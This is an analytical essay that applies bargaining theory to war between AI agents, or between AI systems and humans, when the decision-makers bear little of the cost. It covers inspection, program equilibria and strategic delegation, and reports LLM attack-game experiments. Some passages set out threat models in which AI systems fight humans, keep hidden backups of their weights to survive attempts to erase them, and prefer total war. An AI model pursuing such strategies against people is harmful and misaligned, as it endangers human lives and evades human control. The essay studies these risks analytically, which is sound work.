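A short horizon can also make an agent more peaceful, because the agent discounts later gains as well as later losses. Suppose a war costs 0.2 immediately, and the prize is an oilfield worth 1 that yields its value evenly over ten years. An agent that cares only about the first year counts the full cost but only a tenth of the prize. Its k is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so it would give up the entire oilfield to avoid fighting. Whether a short horizon makes war more or less likely therefore depends on whether the gains arrive before the losses.

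#### Aims satisfied elsewhere

A system that could run from any of a dozen countries might lose almost nothing if a war ruined one of them. But if it does not need that country at all, it also has little reason to fight over it. Its small stakes in the damage and the prize can cancel out, as they did for the citizen with a millionth share of each.

The danger arises when the system wants something from a country whose ruin would not affect it. Suppose the system and a government both claim a large fund. The system's computers are abroad, and the government's attempts to take the fund by force would set off a cyber war that mostly damaged the country's own hospitals and banks. The system could benefit from the whole fund while suffering almost none of the damage, much like the ruler Kant described, who could go to war without losing his country houses.

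A different kind of system might already have everything it needs. If its goal was to preserve one archive, and it had safe copies all over the world, it would have little use for more resources. Losing some of the copies in a war would barely affect its goal, but it would gain nothing by starting one. It might fight only to prevent someone from destroying all the copies.

### How likely costless conflict is

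A war can be a disaster for humans but only a minor loss for an AI system. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers what would follow if this were true by the AI systems' own standards, a condition he calls "Conflict isn't Costly". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) Under this condition, there is no outcome that all the parties prefer to fighting.

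He judges it "prima facie quite unlikely" that conflict would be literally costless for an agent. His two examples are an agent motivated by pure spite and an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Both agents would have negative costs of war, which is different from being indifferent to damage.

In the bargaining model, if costs can't be negative, Clifton's condition can hold only if k is zero on both sides. If only the AI were indifferent to damage, there would still be deals that both it and humans preferred to war, because humans do care about damage.

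Low costs are much more plausible than zero costs. Clifton describes the extreme cases as the end of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences". Less extreme preferences only narrow the bargaining range, which makes other obstacles to peace more dangerous. The obstacles Clifton lists include private information, commitment problems and miscoordination, in which each side commits to a demand without knowing the other's commitment, and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

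Suppose that A could settle for 0.6 or commit itself to demanding 0.7. B will either give way or, because it has made a commitment of its own, fight. A gains 0.1 if B gives way and loses k if B fights. When k is 0.2, demanding 0.7 is worthwhile only if the chance that B will give way is above 67%. When k is 0.01, a chance of just over 9% is enough. In the second case A would risk a war for a fairly small gain, even though it doesn't want a war in either case.

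Clifton also counts a preference for risk as conflict-prone. Suppose an AI system values a share x of the prize at x², and fighting is free for it. A war with a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize is then as good to it as a guaranteed share of 0.77, because 0.77² is about 0.6. If its opponent has a k of 0.2 and will concede up to 0.8, they can still agree, but only on a share between 0.77 and 0.8. Such a system might find expendable copies especially useful, since they would let it take many large gambles without losing the ability to continue.

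Clifton's judgement that AI systems would be unlikely to come through a conflict without losing anything they value is an estimate of what those systems will want, made without measurements of real systems. The need for resources gives it some support, at least for systems with long-run aims, but less for agents with short horizons or systems whose resources are far from the fighting.

### What is left to threaten

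Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose A could seize something worth 0.3, but expects a 0.5 chance that B would destroy one of A's cities in response. If A values the city at 2, it expects to lose 1 and leaves B alone. An AI system that puts no value on the city would expect to lose nothing, so the same threat would not deter it.

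B can still try to make the attack fail. Lin-Greenberg distinguishes threats of future damage from defences that deny an opponent the ability to attack. If B's defences reduced A's chance of seizing the prize from certainty to 0.1, and the attempt used up resources that A values at 0.05, the attack would be worth 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.02 to A. Such defences can deter A even if A does not mind any of the damage B could inflict, as long as a failed attempt uses up something A values.

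B could also threaten the system's resources, such as its computers, electricity or money. Threatening individual copies would have little effect if the system could easily replace them. Threatening the stored weights would be more effective, but B would have to find every backup, and a system that expected such a threat would have a reason to hide more of them. Goldstein adds that data centres may be in cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing many civilians.

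The strongest threat against a system that wanted to keep existing would be to erase every copy of it. But if the system expected B to erase it even after a settlement, it would have as little reason to concede as a leader who faces prison whether he settles or loses.

#### Limits on war

Threats also help limit wars that have already begun. Two countries may fight over a border province without bombing each other's cities, because each knows the other could retaliate in kind. Goldstein worries that AI systems without cities or civilians would lack many of these shared limits.

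He describes the choice between limited and total war as a coordination problem. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Countries can find that confidence in what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise even if they have never discussed them. Schelling's examples included coastlines, national boundaries and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. An army that stops at a river can expect its enemy to understand why, but one that stops in an open field may seem to be pausing before advancing again.

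Focal points for limiting a war usually depend on some similarity between the two sides, such as both having civilians they want to protect. Goldstein argues that any AI system might take part in the fighting, which would blur the line between soldiers and civilians. Distinctions between weapons might also matter less to AI agents, since biological weapons cannot harm software. And the two sides would have no earlier wars from which to judge which limits the other was likely to respect.

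Indifference to damage could create a deeper problem than the lack of focal points. In Goldstein's example, both sides still benefit from mutual restraint. Suppose instead that human restraint spares nothing the AI system values, so a limited war is worth only 0.25 to it. The system then does better by waging total war whatever the humans do. It gets 0.3 instead of 0.25 if they hold back, and 0.1 instead of 0 if they do not. The humans can foresee this and will also wage total war. Both sides end up with 0.1, although even the AI system would have preferred a limited war. Better focal points would not solve this, because the system would gain by crossing them.

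Without limits, a war would be worse but not necessarily more likely to start. Suppose humans have a 0.4 chance of winning. They would concede up to 0.8 of the prize to avoid a war if they expected it to do them harm equal to 0.2 of the prize, and the whole prize if they expected harm equal to 0.4. The bargaining range would be wider, but much of it would be terrible for humans.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing limits deliberately, along with broader measures such as giving AI systems their own territory. One idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish "price lists" for military attacks. For a war with AI systems, the list might pair each human city with a computer cluster that humans would destroy if the AI side attacked the city. The list would restrain an AI system only if it would lose more from the cluster's destruction than it would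 gain from the attack. If the system kept backups and could rent other computers by the next morning, humans would need to list a different target.

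## Whether mutual transparency prevents war when both sides pay little

Whether inspection prevents a war depends on what would have caused it. In the examples below, A has a 0.6 chance, on average, of winning a prize worth 1, and a war costs each side 0.2. Each side's decision-maker counts the whole prize but only 5% of that cost, and gains nothing privately from fighting. This makes k 0.01 for each side, so the range of settlements that both prefer to war is 0.02 wide, compared with 0.4 if both counted the full cost.

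### Hidden strength

Suppose B's army is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. A has a 0.45 chance of beating a strong B and a 0.75 chance of beating a weak one, and thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A makes a single demand, and they fight if B refuses.

If both sides count the full cost of war, a strong B will concede up to 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 and a weak B up to 0.95. A can demand 0.65 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 0.95, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and war against a strong B is worth only 0.25 to A. Demanding 0.95 therefore gives A 0.60 on average, which is less than the certain 0.65, so A demands 0.65 and there is no war.

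At 5% of the cost, a strong B will concede 0.46 and a weak B 0.76. A gets 0.46 if it demands 0.46, and an average of (0.5 × 0.76) + (0.5 × 0.44) = 0.60 if it demands 0.76. A therefore makes the larger demand, which leads to war half the time.

More generally, let q be the probability that B is strong, and let p_L and p_H be A's chances of beating a strong B and a weak B. A gambles on the larger demand if

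(1 − q)(p_H − p_L) > q(k_A + k_B)

The left side is what A expects to gain by asking a weak B for more, and the right side is what A expects to lose because a strong B fights. In the example, A expects to gain 0.15 and to lose 0.2 at full cost, but only 0.01 at 5% of that cost. A gambles at full cost only if B is less than 43% likely to be strong, but at 5% it gambles whenever that probability is below 94%. It may therefore make a demand that it knows will probably lead to war.

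Inspection prevents this war. If A can verify B's strength before making a demand, it asks a strong B for 0.46 and a weak B for 0.76, and either will accept. A strong B may even volunteer the information, provided that A's smaller demand leaves it slightly better off than fighting. If strong countries let inspectors in, A can infer that a country that keeps them out is weak. Economists call this unravelling. As DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the possibility of verified disclosure is often enough by itself to remove the problem.

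But disclosing a strength can also destroy it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributed much of this disagreement to things only Japan knew, such as how well its army had trained and how much its spies had learned about Russian forces. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality. Inspectors could have verified those claims, but even with inspectors, explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to prevent it.

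### Hidden reluctance to fight

Now suppose that both sides know the odds, but A does not know how much B minds fighting. As far as A knows, k_B could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. If A demands 0.6 + y, B refuses whenever k_B is below y, which has a probability of y/K. A's average gain over a settlement at 0.6 is therefore y(1 − y/K) − k_A(y/K). This is largest when y = (K − k_A)/2, so the probability of war is

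½(1 − k_A/K)

as long as k_A is no larger than K.

If k_A is 0.2 and K is 0.4, B's cost also averages 0.2, A demands 0.7, and there is a 25% chance of war. If both decision-makers count only 5% of these costs, k_A is 0.01 and K is 0.02. A then demands 0.605, and the chance of war is still 25%. A minds war less, but it also has less to gain by pushing B, which will concede very little. Hidden strength is more dangerous than hidden costs because the difference between a strong army and a weak one stays the same when the decision-makers care less about costs.

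The result changes if only one side's cost falls. If k_A is 0.01 while K stays at 0.4, A demands 0.795 and the chance of war rises to 49%. If K is 0.02 while k_A stays at 0.2, A demands only 0.6 and there is no war, because the little extra that B might concede isn't worth the risk of war. In this model, an AI agent that ignores most of the cost raises the chance of war if it makes the demands and lowers it if it only answers them.

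Inspection prevents the war in every version, because A can see what B will concede and ask for that. Inspecting an AI agent would mean examining its aims as well as its weapons.

Inspecting aims could also remove reputation as a reason to fight. Fearon noted that a leader may choose a costly war so that other countries do not think he is reluctant to fight, which is one explanation for the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam. Suppose that fighting today would make B look tough and win it an extra 0.05 in later disputes. That gain is worth a cost of 0.01 but not 0.2. If future opponents could inspect B's aims directly, they would learn nothing from watching it fight.

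### First strikes and shifts in power

Two sides that know each other's strength and aims may still fight if each gains by attacking first. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Suppose that A has a 0.65 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.55 chance if B does. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is at least 0.65 − k_A, and B will keep to it only if A's share is at most 0.55 + k_B. At full cost (k_A = k_B = 0.2), any share for A between 0.45 and 0.75 satisfies both. At 5% of that cost, A needs at least 0.64 and B will allow at most 0.56, so no settlement is safe, although both would prefer a division at 0.6 to a war that they started at the same moment. In general, peace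 can last only if the advantage of striking first, here 0.1, is no larger than k_A + k_B.

Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself. In July 1914, European leaders apparently believed that attacking first gave a very large advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. This history is less reassuring when decision-makers hardly mind a war. If k is 0.01 on both sides, a first-strike advantage of just over two percentage points is enough to make every settlement unsafe.

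A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will soon rise to 0.65 and stay there. Once A is stronger, it will insist on at least 0.65 − k_A, whatever it promises now. If both sides bear the full cost of war, B would get 0.2 by fighting today and at most 0.55 by waiting, so it waits. If they bear only 5% of the cost, B would get 0.39 by fighting today and at most 0.36 by waiting, so it fights.

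*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that, in general, war breaks out if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If both care enough about the future, the surplus in this example is k_A + k_B. The largest shift that peace can survive therefore falls with that sum, from 0.4 to 0.02. Giving B the whole prize while A is still weak would do little to compensate B if A will be stronger next month, because one month of the prize is worth little compared with the years that follow.

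Powell applied the same reasoning to land that gives its owner a military advantage, such as a mountain pass. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, handing over the pass leads to war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d). When d is 0.4, this threshold is 0.67, which is more than most mountain passes could provide. If the decision-makers count the destruction as only 0.02, the threshold falls to about 0.02, and many small concessions become too dangerous to make.

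In these examples, both sides already know everything about each other's strength and aims. Inspectors can still help if a first strike works only by surprise, because they would let B see A's forces getting ready. They help less if the attack is over before B can react, and they cannot stop A from growing stronger.

### Promises between language models

Governments often talk to each other to reduce the fear of an attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether talking makes a difference between language models. In each period, two agents running on the same model chose either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing. Peace was the second-best outcome, an attack by both was third, and doing nothing while the other attacked was the worst. The agents did not know how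 many periods the game would last.

Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times, 20 with each of four models. When the agents could not communicate, 65% of games ended in war. When they could exchange non-binding messages, 42.5% did. Messages reduced the share of wars by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Google's Gemini, but by only 5 for GPT-5. Anthropic's Sonnet never started a war in either version.

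Chupilkin attributed the fall in wars to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the wars suggests another cause. An agent could not read the other's message until the following period. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, and with messages, 33 of the 34 did. Almost all of the fall therefore happened before either agent had read anything. The models may have attacked less because the instructions mentioned that they would be able to communicate, which perhaps made peace seem easier to achieve or made the game seem to be about cooperation.

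Letting agents send messages also did little to protect those that didn't attack. The number of games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which only one attacked rose from 25 to 27.

The agents could exchange messages but had no way to verify them, so one could promise peace and attack in the same period. Neither had hidden strength to reveal, since both knew how each of them ranked the outcomes. Like the gunslingers, they faced a problem of trust. The game does not show whether models attack more readily when war harms them less, because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. A closer test would let each agent verify the other's instructions before the first move, and would vary how bad it was for both to attack.

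In another version, Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and every game ended in war. In the last period, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it attacks. If both agents expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Three quarters of these wars began immediately.

### Programs that read each other

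Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they play only once. In the program equilibrium that Tennenholtz described in 2004, each program cooperates if the other's code matches its own.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling, who wrote in the 1950s that a player can gain by making a commitment that depends on what the other does. Howard studied such commitments in 1971, but in his games only one player at a time could respond to the other's action. If both try to, each can end up waiting for the other. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by letting players choose commitment devices that respond to each other, such as a program that reads the other player's program. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that they also let players enter the game without committing to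 anything. A government could therefore decline to submit a program, although the other side's program could respond to a refusal by fighting.

In the first-strike example, both sides could give control of their weapons to a program that settles at 0.6 if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. If A submits a program that would strike first, B's program reads it and attacks at the same moment. A then has a 0.6 chance of winning instead of 0.65, so war is worth 0.59 to A, 0.01 less than the settlement. The programs remove the advantage of striking first, so even a very small k is enough to prevent war. For a rising power, the program would also have to bind A after A had grown stronger, and B would need to verify that A could not replace the program.

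However, a small k leaves little room for mistakes in inspection. Suppose k is 5% and A hides an order to strike first. If B misses the order, A gets 0.65 − 0.01 = 0.64, which is 0.04 more than the settlement. If B finds it, they fight and A ends up with 0.01 less than the settlement. A will therefore cheat if B has more than a 20% chance of missing the order. At full cost, a successful surprise attack is worth only 0.45 to A, so A would not cheat even if B could inspect nothing. If striking first gave A a 0.9 chance of winning, B would have to catch a third of hidden orders to deter A at full cost, but about 97% at 5%.

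Requiring an exact match also makes programs fight any program with different code, even one designed to settle. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed programs that simulate each other instead. Each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Without the chance of unconditional cooperation, each program might simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

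An attacker can exploit that unconditional part, which matters more when the attacker loses little from war. Suppose that with probability ε, B's program stands down whatever A does, letting A take the whole prize without a fight. A then gets 0.4 more than it would from a settlement at 0.6. Otherwise, B fights back and A loses k_A. If A bears the full loss from war, attacking is worthwhile only if ε is above a third. If A bears 5% of that loss, attacking is worthwhile if ε is above 2.4%.

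### Sharing secrets only with a program that will not misuse them

Agents that can read each other's programs can still face the problem Japan had in 1904, when revealing its strength would have exposed its plans. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which country B's army may be strong or weak, and B has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Inspectors who assess the army will also learn where the site is, and country A could then attack it even if the two countries settle their dispute. Without inspection, A will not risk attacking either place, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it would gain by choosing the right one. A strong B may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that inspection could have prevented.

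DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. B's program reads A's program before revealing anything. If A's program will share A's own information, accept the agreed settlement and not exploit the weak point, B's program reveals B's strength. If not, it keeps the information secret and punishes A. Because A's program makes the same checks, neither side has to disclose first.

They proved a folk theorem, which describes all the outcomes that can be stable in a game. In their game, any achievable outcome can be stable if it gives every player, however strong or weak, at least what that player could expect if the others were punishing it. Peaceful settlements can meet this condition even when each side begins with secrets about its strength.

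By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) found that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the balance of power is private information, even if the two sides can write and enforce any contract. The results differ because DiGiovanni and Clifton allow verified disclosure, so a weak country can refuse to reveal its strength but cannot pretend to be strong.

Their theorem holds even when war costs little, but a lower cost limits what the threat of retaliation can enforce. At full cost, the threat of war can hold A to any settlement that gives it at least 0.4. At 5% of that cost, the settlement must give A at least 0.59. Suppose that the settlement at 0.6 also forbids attacks on B's power grid, and that breaking this rule would be worth 0.03 to A. If B's program responds with war, A loses 0.01, so A still gains 0.02 by breaking the rule, even though retaliation is guaranteed.

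Nobody can yet build programs like these for governments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough or able to make the necessary commitments. A side would have to prove that the code it shared really controlled its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both AI agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other but not act outside it. The copies would report only what the original agents had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

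AI systems from different developers may also find it hard to understand each other. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in millions of numbers, with no explicit line of code for a rule like "do not attack first". DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could read each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the similar objection that revealing a model's source code may be impractical and that different systems may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

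### What inspection is worth to the people who decide

Decision-makers who hardly mind war also have little reason to pay to prevent it. If a war is otherwise certain, avoiding it saves the two countries 0.4 in total but saves their decision-makers only 0.02. The decision-makers will therefore refuse an inspection that costs them more than 0.02 between them, however they divide the bill, even though the countries would benefit from any inspection that cost less than 0.4.

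Inspection is worth even less when war is only a possibility. In the hidden-strength example, the chance of war is 50%, so inspection saves the countries 0.2 on average and the decision-makers 0.01. A gets all of that 0.01, because A always demands as much as B will concede. B would have no reason to pay for inspection unless A agreed to demand less.

Whether a ruler agrees to inspection depends partly on what kind of loss it involves. A ruler who ignores 95% of the harm war does to his citizens may also ignore 95% of the taxes they pay for inspectors. If the inspection cost taxpayers 0.1, he would count it as only 0.005 and might well agree. He is more likely to object to losses he feels in full, such as giving up secrets or the freedom to attack.

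Suppose that B can disclose its strength only by letting inspectors see everything, including a weak point, and that it expects to lose another 0.05 of the prize as a result. If both governments count the full cost of a war that is otherwise certain, A can compensate B and both will still be better off. If avoiding the war saves them only 0.02 between them, that is too little for A to compensate B. Conditional disclosure would therefore be especially useful to decision-makers with low costs of war, since it could prevent the loss and remove the need for compensation.

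#### When peace is expensive

Staying at peace may be expensive. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason for rational countries to fight, alongside private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes. Powell argued that a country may attack if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower appears to have considered this argument for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. He wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of staying far enough ahead indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

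Suppose that A and B are AI systems that fight with expendable copies. A war would end their rivalry for good, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.01 of the prize by fighting. To stay safe without a war, each must permanently set aside computing power worth 0.03 of the prize. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, matching their chances of winning a war, A ends up with 0.57 and B with 0.37. If they fight, A can expect 0.59 and B 0.39. No other split would make both prefer peace, because peace leaves them 0.94 to share and war leaves them 0.98. If each would lose 0.2 by fighting, both would rather settle and maintain their defences.

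Arms control could make those defences unnecessary, and inspection could verify that both sides complied. But if inspection cost the two systems more than 0.02 in total, they would again prefer war. By contrast, if taxpayers paid for a human ruler's defences and he counted only 5% of the cost, he would have little reason to start a war to save their money.

### Demands that do not match

Two sides that can see everything about each other may still disagree about how to divide the prize. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who commit to bargaining programs. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. If Bob has committed to demanding 70%, they fight, even though each can read the other's program.

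This can happen because the agents do not have to commit at the same time or with full knowledge of each other. Bob might make a tough commitment early, hoping Alice will see it and adapt. She might then refuse to look until she has made her own commitment, so that he cannot influence her, and he could do the same. The model does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem describes only equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that cooperation can fail when several efficient outcomes each seem fair and the programs aim for different ones.

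Such a disagreement is easier to resolve when the decision-makers count the full cost of war. Suppose that A's program proposes a share of 0.65 for A because A did more to develop the territory, while B's proposes 0.55 for A because more of B's people live there. If both sides count the full cost, each would rather accept the other's proposal than fight. If they count only 5% of the cost, neither will accept, because A expects 0.59 from war and is offered 0.55, while B expects 0.39 and is offered 0.35.

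They could still toss a coin to choose between the proposals. This would give A 0.6 on average, so both sides would prefer it to war if their programs made the loser accept the result. But they would have to agree on the coin toss before locking in their demands. If each side bore its full losses from war, such an agreement would leave each 0.2 better off. Here it would leave each only 0.01 better off, so neither has much reason to delay a commitment that might win it more.

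### When both sides can see that there is no deal

Inspection alone cannot produce a settlement if k_A + k_B is negative, as with the leader who gains privately from war and insists on 0.64 when B will concede only 0.61. If B does not know the least he will accept, it may keep negotiating in the hope that he will settle for less. Inspection would end that hope and might make war come sooner.

Powell described a similar pattern in Britain's dealings with Hitler in the 1930s, although he did not attribute it to a negative cost of war. While Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, it made concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely as it learned this.

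Programs that can bind both sides to the result of a lottery may do better. Powell pointed out that for any war there is a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. Both sides should prefer the lottery as long as they would lose something by fighting, even if they enjoy taking risks. A lottery would also work for the agent told that only the whole prize counts as winning. That agent would accept a 0.61 chance of winning by lottery because a war gives it only a 0.6 chance.

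Mutual transparency would prevent war even between Jackson and Morelli's two leaders with a bias of 3, whom no fixed payment can keep at peace. Both leaders would rather toss a coin for the wealth of 40 that the winner of a war would take from the loser than fight for it, since the toss avoids the war's damage. Their citizens might reasonably object to such a bet, although it is better for them than the war. The leader who lost the toss would want to break his promise to pay, so the programs would need control of the money beforehand.

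A lottery cannot replace war if the decision-maker wants the fighting itself. An AI agent whose operators reward it for every enemy computer it destroys gets no such reward from a coin toss. If that reward is larger than the total costs the two decision-makers count, they will fight even if their programs can read each other perfectly and keep every promise.

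## Whether transparency rewards choosing a delegate that does not mind fighting

A government that lets an AI agent decide about war also chooses what the agent cares about, and it may base that choice on how it expects the other side to react. Economists call this strategic delegation. If an agent that hardly minds fighting gets better terms only when the other side can see its preferences, then mutual transparency gives each government a reason to deploy one.

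In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2. Suppose the two sides always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. If both agents count the full cost, A gets 0.6. If A switches to an agent with a k of zero, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and A gets 0.7, even though neither army has changed and a war would do as much damage as before. If B had not noticed the switch, it would have offered 0.6 and A would have gained nothing.

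An agent that slightly prefers war does even better for A. With a k of −0.19, it insists on 0.79, which B will still concede. But B can also choose an agent that does not mind war. If both agents have a k of zero, A gets 0.6 again, but the range of divisions they would both accept has shrunk to a single point, so a small misjudgement could start a war that costs each country 0.2. If both have a k of −0.19, they would not both accept any division of the prize.

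### Lawyers, managers and generals

The idea that a binding public contract with a third party can serve as a commitment goes back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960, according to *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002). The paper illustrates it with a game in which player 1 makes player 2 one of two offers. The low offer gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, and the high offer gives player 1 $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept $1 rather than nothing, so player 1 makes the low offer. But player 2 could hire an agent who gets paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If player 1 can read that contract, she makes the high offer.

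Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) applied similar reasoning to companies. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner gains by making his manager care about more than profit. Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* gives a simple version with two firms. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and sells for 40 minus the total number produced. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 100. An owner who also rewards his manager for sales can raise his own profit to 112.5, because the rival sees that the manager will produce more and cuts back. If both owners do this, neither firm cuts back and each earns only 72.

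Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price instead, owners distort their managers' incentives to make them less aggressive. A less aggressive manager charges more, which encourages the rival to charge more too. So an aggressive delegate is not always an advantage. It helps when the other side responds by giving way, as B does when it concedes a larger share of the prize to avoid a war.

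Jackson and Morelli say their model is closest to work such as Stephen Jones's 1989 paper *Have Your Lawyer Call My Lawyer*, which combines delegation with bargaining. In their model, unlike in Jones's, the choice of agents affects what happens if the talks fail, because a leader's bias changes how he values war.

### When countries choose biased leaders

Jackson and Morelli asked what bias an ordinary citizen, whose incentives match the country's, would want her leader to have. If countries cannot pay each other for peace, she wants a leader with a bias of 1, who makes the same choices she would. If they can, and the side that takes the money keeps its word, she may want a leader who gives gains more weight than losses.

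In the example, the two countries with wealth of 100 described earlier each choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3. Fighting costs each country 10 on average, and a leader with a bias of 3 demands the same amount in return for peace. The table shows what each country gains or loses on average.

| | B's leader has a bias of 1 | B's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's leader has a bias of 1** | Peace without payment: A 0, B 0 | A pays for peace: A −10, B +10 |
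| **A's leader has a bias of 3** | B pays for peace: A +10, B −10 | War: A −10, B −10 |

Two unbiased leaders keep the peace, but this is not an equilibrium, because either country could gain 10 by switching to a biased leader. Jackson and Morelli compared the situation to the Hawk-Dove game, in which two aggressive players hurt each other and a cautious player gives way to an aggressive one. They wrote that one country will have a biased leader and the other will not, unless the countries choose at random.

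Jackson and Morelli's description is not quite right when the bias is exactly 3. A country that faces such a leader loses 10 whether it pays or fights, so it loses nothing by choosing a biased leader too. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both countries to choose biased leaders, which leads to war. The description does fit a slightly lower bias. A leader with a bias of 2, for example, demands only 5, so an unbiased opponent would rather pay than fight.

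Even then, the countries have to work out which of them will give way. Suppose each must choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 2 without knowing the other's choice. In one equilibrium, each chooses the leader with a bias of 2 half the time, and they fight a quarter of the time.

If countries can choose leaders with any bias, there is always an equilibrium that avoids war. In every such equilibrium, both leaders have a bias of at least 1, and at least one has a bias above 1. In the example, these equilibria range from biases of 3 and 1, with a payment of 10, through biases of 2 and 1.25, with a payment of 5, to biases of 1.5 each, with no payment. In other equilibria, both leaders have a bias above 3 and the countries fight. Jackson and Morelli considered these less reasonable, because a country would choose such an extreme leader only if it expected the other to do the same.

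If one country chooses its leader first and the other can see the choice, the first country chooses a leader with a bias of 3 and gets 10. Governments deploying AI agents might therefore rush to choose first, leaving less time to test the agents.

#### Wars that begin with the choice of leader

In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, country A chooses its leader before anyone knows whether the winner of a war would take 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth. At 40%, a leader with a bias of 3 demands 10 and gets it. At 60%, he demands 16.7, but an unbiased opponent still expects to lose only 10 by fighting, so it refuses and there is a war. A leader with a bias of 2 would demand 5 at 40% and 10 at 60%, and would never have to fight.

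If the lower figure is 90% likely, the leader with a bias of 3 gets A an average of 8, and the leader with a bias of 2 gets it 5.5. A therefore chooses the more biased leader and accepts a 10% chance of war. It makes this choice whenever the lower figure is more than 80% likely. Both countries know exactly what is at stake by the time they fight, so inspection during the crisis would not help.

Jackson and Morelli concluded that payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war. Treaties let countries collect money for staying at peace, which gives them a reason to choose biased leaders, and some of those leaders will end up in wars that nobody planned. Programs that can bind both sides to a settlement would act as unusually reliable treaties, so they could have the same effect.

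A government could reduce this risk by adjusting its AI agent as circumstances changed. When the stakes rose to 60%, A could lower its agent's bias from 3 to 2 and still collect 10. But if B knew that A could adjust the agent, B might refuse to pay and wait for A to lower the bias further.

In their extension of the model, Krainin and Slinkman found that a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war. When power is uneven, it may select one who eventually leads it into war. They suggested that particularly disadvantaged rebel groups might choose aggressive leaders for this reason.

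An enforced coin toss like the one in the previous section would prevent war between two leaders with a bias of 3, but it would also remove the main penalty for choosing a biased leader. However, a leader who likes gambling this much would pay up to 10 of his country's wealth to toss the coin rather than fight, and an unbiased opponent could exploit this by charging him for the toss.

### What the other side has to see

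If B cannot see the instructions that A gives its agent, B's offer cannot depend on them. A then does best with an agent that accepts any offer better than war, because a tougher agent would only reject offers that A wants. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts do not work as commitments if both sides know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

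B might still learn something from seeing that A is using an agent. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, player 1 may see that player 2 has hired an agent but not what the contract says. Hiring costs money, and player 2 would not pay for an agent who accepts the low offer, since he could accept it himself for free. Player 1 should therefore guess that the agent is tough and make the high offer. In other equilibria, player 1 would assume that any agent was weak, so player 2 never hires one. Koçkesen and Ok argued that this assumption is unreasonable.

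The same inference is much weaker for AI agents. Government A may use one because it is fast or cheap, so B can infer little from that choice about whether A wants a tough negotiator. B would have to inspect the agent's aims to find out. Transparency could therefore give A an incentive to choose an agent that does not mind fighting, which A would not otherwise have.

#### Imperfect inspection

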